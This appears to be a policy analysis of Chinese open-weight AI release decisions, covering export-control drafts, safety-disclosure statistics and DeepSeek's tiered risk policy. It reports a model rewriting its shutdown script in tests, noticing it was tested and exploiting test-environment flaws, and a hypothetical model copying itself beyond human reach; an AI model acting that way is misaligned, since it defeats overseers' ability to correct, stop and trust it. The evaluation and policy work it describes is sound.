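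"Converging" is probably too strong. Most of the evidence is proposals by legal scholars, and Cheung and Wang acknowledge that the idea has not reached legislation. The meetings with companies are better evidence that officials wanted some restriction, but their concern may have been different, since they raised the possibility of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* likewise found it unclear whether the talk of export limits came from worries about safety or about losing know-how.

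Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided whether to do so. The government can stop a release, so allowing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 showed that it did not consider their risks unacceptable. He expects it to intervene only if the risks it cannot reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits of release.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will be the trigger, because the state already monitors the domestic internet closely. A cyber catastrophe traced to a Chinese model is a more plausible trigger, but an attacker would also need expertise and computing power, and China was already vulnerable to skilled foreign states. A demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen might also alarm leaders, though they could respond by requiring cleaner training data or better refusals.

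He adds that Chinese officials may feel they have time. If the leading Chinese models are about six months behind the American ones, new dangers should appear in the United States first. This is a plausible account of how officials might think, but the policy is risky because the warning time shrinks as Chinese models catch up, and a release cannot be undone. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen, thought China might find open models too dangerous to release once they approached the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

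### Chinese arguments for openness and for limits

Part of the Chinese case for open weights is that they spread Chinese technology. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sees open source as a way to draw on developers around the world, which matters because China has far less computing power than the United States.

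Security is another reason for openness. Banks, ministries and the armed forces can run downloaded weights offline, inspect and test them, and adapt them to classified data. No supplier can cut off their access. Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty, but worried that neither developers nor regulators can trace modified copies.

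A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little, because few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China. The United States does, the engineer said, but it has stronger models anyway. This argument is somewhat persuasive for large automated cyberattacks. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a small group might need only a few good answers from a model running on a single rented machine.

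Scholars who favour limits start from the fact that nobody can recall the weights. Their proposals differ mainly in how they would draw the line:

- Huang Li would ban publication of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find system vulnerabilities.
- Chen Bing of Nankai University would require only a regulatory filing for basic technology, but export controls and a security assessment for frontier technology. Developers would in principle not open technology that bears on national security, or would do so only within strict limits.
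- Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University would sort models by capability and by how far they could spread, and would create a permanent centre to assess open-source risks. They do not think open models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capability could quickly change this.

Huang's rule comes closest to a release limit based on dangerous capabilities. As worded, it is probably too broad, because almost any good programming model can find some vulnerabilities. A workable version would need a threshold for how much a model can help. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences instead wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to have legal power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI, subject to strict criteria. This power could stop a model before its release.

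### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding forty technologies to China's export-control list, twenty-three of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The ban would also cover agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work. Other AI technologies would be restricted, so companies could still export them if they followed the rules. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the proposal targets the highest-ranked models.

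The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreign customers could still use them through websites, apps and APIs. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Concordia AI wrote in its October newsletter that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

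The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim of these controls, but they depend on a model's ranking, training data and customers, none of which shows whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The controls could therefore require a licence for a harmless top-ranked model but not for a lower-ranked one with a dangerous speciality. The exemption for public technology applies however dangerous the technology is.

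The draft could still give the government a checkpoint it has so far lacked. The first publication of a restricted model's weights would presumably need a licence, and officials could ask for evaluation results before granting one. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies already have to register some transfers in advance, under a requirement in place since 16 October.

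## How Chinese companies decide whether to publish weights, July to December 2026

### How often companies publish safety results

Chinese law does not require tests for dangerous capabilities, so each developer decides what to test before it publishes weights and how much to disclose. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, counted how often the leading companies disclosed anything. It reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures:

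| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, published at any time (includes the 9) | 31 | 3.6% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases belong to neither the 31 nor the 813. Their developers had probably disclosed something about safety, but no test result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the firm counted only concrete results tied to a particular version, so a general assurance that a company red-teams its models would not have qualified.

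Results for sixteen models appeared only after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Similarly, DeepSeek published its detailed results for R1 eight months after the weights.

The count includes only published results, so a company that tested every model thoroughly and kept the results private would score zero. It also includes models from as far back as 2021, when few could do anything dangerous. But the age of those models doesn't explain much of the gap, because 93% of the reasoning models, which are mostly recent, had no published results either.

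The content of the nine launch-day disclosures is more worrying than their number. Four described behavioural safety, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests, and only three documents covered the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats, which matters most for an open-weight model. In nearly every case, then, outsiders could not tell whether a test result had played any part in the decision to publish.

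### Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba

Antipov reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to receiving a proper capability evaluation. That is to Zhipu's credit, but the company has not published a framework with a threshold, so readers cannot tell what result would have led it to keep the weights private.

Concordia AI later compared GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with a DeepSeek model it was assessing. The comparison came too late to affect the release of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

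Alibaba seems to decide whether to publish a model's weights mainly by the model's size and commercial value. TechNode reported that in early December 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a model that accepts several kinds of input and up to a million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of text. Going by Alibaba's usual naming, it has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them at a time. Qwen3-Max, whose weights Alibaba has not published, is far larger.

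Releasing the weights of small models while selling access to large ones keeps some dangerous abilities out of models the public can download, but only as a side effect of a commercial choice. If Alibaba's competitors began releasing the weights of their largest models, Alibaba might have less commercial reason to withhold its own, and none of its promises would prevent it from releasing them.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

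DeepSeek went considerably further, publishing a 12-page summary of its systemic risk management policy on its website on 3 December. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that others have described the policy as China's first frontier risk policy tailored to open-weight distribution. No regulator enforces it. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that DeepSeek itself calls it an internal framework.

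The policy covers four areas of risk:

- **Cyberattacks**, which become easier for people with little skill.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, such as help with designing or developing a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning persuasion or deception on a large scale.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. This includes models that copy or improve themselves.

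DeepSeek evaluates what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the mitigations work. It distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). This distinction is sound for a hosted model but less reassuring for a downloadable one, because users can change its inclinations.

DeepSeek offers its models both through its website and API and as downloadable weights, and it now approves each form of release separately.

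Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek must also test the model in all four areas without server-side safeguards. *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026) shows why this is needed, reporting that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of Concordia AI's test cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them.

This is better than testing only the hosted product, but it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. A more relevant test would use a copy that DeepSeek has fine-tuned not to refuse. No such test appears in the published accounts of the policy.

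### The three tiers

DeepSeek assigns each candidate a tier by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model at the time and the leading closed models available through an API. It compares them separately in each risk area, because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be the best in the world at something dangerous.

| Tier in a given area | How the candidate compares | What DeepSeek needs before publishing weights |
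|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, mitigations, consideration of a phased release, and approval from the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that confirms a documented safety margin |

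A red-line analysis assesses how close the model comes to an outcome that DeepSeek regards as intolerable. The company refers to categories in version 2.0 of the framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI for its red lines. The safety margin is the distance between a red line and the residual risk. At L3, DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the analysis confirms a safety margin, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). This condition is close to the central promise of the Seoul commitments, which DeepSeek never signed.

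If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. Removing the capability is difficult for open weights because DeepSeek would need to show that users couldn't easily train it back in.

In a phased release, DeepSeek could offer the model as a hosted service first. It would then see how people try to misuse the model before publishing the weights, which it cannot undo.

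The policy also considers the benefits of openness. DeepSeek argues that security teams can run open models on their own machines and that the wider community can build safety tools with them. This argument is fairly strong for cyberattacks, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in the same way. Even for cyberattacks, defenders benefit most if they get the model before attackers do, which favours giving it to vetted users first.

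### A worked example

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a new model and wants to publish its weights. The company's evaluators run the model without server-side safeguards and score it out of 100 in each area, with higher scores for more dangerous abilities. The numbers here are invented, and a real assessment would draw on many tests.

| Risk area | Candidate | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
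|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 48 | 60 | 78 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 52 | 58 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 31 | 50 | L2 |
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 55 | 70 | L3 |

The candidate passes the ordinary assessment for chemical and biological risks and for manipulation, and those areas need nothing more.

Clearing the model on loss of control takes more work. The evaluators test how close it comes to a red line, such as copying itself to other machines and staying out of human reach. They find that it can set up a copy but cannot keep it running for long. The developers add training that makes the model less likely to try, the evaluators test it again, and the ethics committee approves this part of the release.

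The model matches the best closed models in cyberattacks, so DeepSeek needs a documented margin. The evaluators find that the model often takes over a simulated network but fails when someone is actively defending it. It fails mostly because it stops after an error, and a moderately skilled user could write software that makes it try again, so the evaluators conclude that they cannot document a sufficient margin.

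DeepSeek therefore withholds the weights. It cannot release the model's abilities in the three acceptable areas without those in the fourth, because the same weights contain them all. It could still offer the model through its API, with filters and monitoring, if it gets the separate approval for hosted use. It could also try to remove the hacking ability and restart the assessment.

If the model had failed for a reason that users could not easily fix, the evaluators might have documented a margin and the committee could have approved publishing the weights. The whole decision depends on judging whether users could fix the cause of the failure easily, and two competent teams could easily disagree about that.

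### Where DeepSeek's current flagship would fall

The tiers leave out a lot, as the case of DeepSeek's flagship open-weight model, V4 Pro 0813, shows. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of the model, and the result appeared about a week before the policy. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself. DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two had agreed the fee in advance.

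Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in every area it tested. If DeepSeek's own measurements gave the same result, the model would be L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis or a committee vote.

The model still poses some risks. It did better than the human baseline on some biological tests, and 范 reports that it might help users troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. It could also help users find and exploit software flaws, although it could not carry out a complete attack on a real online target by itself.

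Its refusals were also fragile. When testers kept adapting their jailbreaks, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points. The gain was largest in biology, so running the downloaded weights without guardrails would reduce safety most there. Concordia AI warned against inferring lower deployment risk from lower dangerous capability, an inference close to the assumption behind the L1 tier.

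In the tests of shutdown resistance and goal drift, the model often noticed that it was being tested. It also tended to look up answers or exploit flaws in the test environment. Its behaviour in ordinary use could therefore be better or worse than the scores suggest. Concordia AI tested the model through an API, so it did not retrain the weights as an attacker might.

### When a rival's release changes the tier

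A model's tier can change even if its capabilities don't. In the worked example, the candidate scores 35 for loss of control and the strongest open-weight model scores 31, which puts the candidate in L2. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 40, the candidate falls to L1, and DeepSeek no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval in that area.

The argument for this rule is that releasing the weaker model adds little marginal risk. Someone who wants a dangerous model can already download the rival's, so withholding a weaker one would mean some loss to researchers and businesses while barely hindering an attacker. Comparing two models' risks is also easier than measuring one model's absolute risk, since evaluators only need to run both through the same tests and see which does better.

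This is a good argument about any one release, provided the two models are substitutes, but they may not be. DeepSeek's model could be cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune, or better at a particular task in a way that doesn't show up in the overall score.

The argument is worse when a whole industry uses it as a rule. Suppose the red line for cyberattacks is at 80 on the invented scale, though nobody knows this, and the strongest open model scores 55. One company publishes a model that scores 62, another publishes one that scores 69, and a third publishes one that scores 76. Each can say that its release added only a little risk, but after a few more rounds the best open model is past the red line. Risk keeps rising because each release becomes the baseline for the next and nobody can withdraw the earlier ones.

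DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this. An L1 release cannot raise the maximum capability of open models, since by definition a stronger open model already exists. A DeepSeek release that would raise it is L2 or L3 and needs a red-line analysis. If every developer followed the same policy and did the analysis honestly, the maximum should stop rising before it reaches the red line.

But other developers have made no such promise, so how much scrutiny DeepSeek's models receive would depend on what the least careful developer publishes. If that developer published a model that scored 85, DeepSeek could publish one that scored 84 as L1, with no red-line analysis.

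A stranger problem with the upper boundary is that another company's launch can lower a model's risk level. If an American company launched a closed model that scored 80 for cyberattacks, DeepSeek's candidate, at 72, would drop from L3 to L2 and would no longer be explicitly required to have a documented margin. Marginal risk is a poor justification for this drop, because nobody can download the American model.

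DeepSeek could fix most of this by doing a red-line analysis for every model and using the tiers only to decide how thorough each analysis should be. For a weak model, the analysis might take an afternoon.

### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

The ethics committee must approve the weights of any L2 or L3 model. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice-chairpersons, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary.

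These people know the models well, but they all work for a company that benefits from popular releases. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires its evaluation teams to be independent of the teams that manage releases. That should protect the measurements from pressure, but it does less to protect the final decision, which is made by a committee that includes management and product staff. 刘 doubts that companies will reliably keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. Requiring an outside assessment of L3 models would help, and the V4 Pro assessment shows that DeepSeek can arrange one without controlling the findings.

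The committee also has a lot of discretion, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits. There are decent reasons for this. Models quickly outgrow benchmarks, so a threshold that seems strict in December might be meaningless by the following summer. A precise number can also give false confidence if the test misses the danger.

But without any number, people judge whether a margin is sufficient after seeing the results, possibly with a launch date approaching. Even the tiers involve judgement, since a gap of 35 to 31 could be noise and several tests in one area may give conflicting results. DeepSeek could commit itself without losing flexibility by writing down, before each round of testing, which results would block the release.

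DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full margin analyses either. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model nearly helped someone make a pathogen could be dangerous. Redacted versions would still let outsiders judge whether the reasoning was serious.

DeepSeek has promised to state in the model card, the document that accompanies each release, which risks it evaluated and why it published the model. Chinese developers rarely disclose anything at launch, so this could be a substantial change, but its value will depend on the details. A statement that DeepSeek assessed four risks and found them acceptable would not have counted as a result in SemiAnalysis's review. If the card gives the tier in each area, the reference models and the scores, other researchers can download the weights and repeat the comparison. They could then catch a mistaken L1 rating, though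 only after the model was public.
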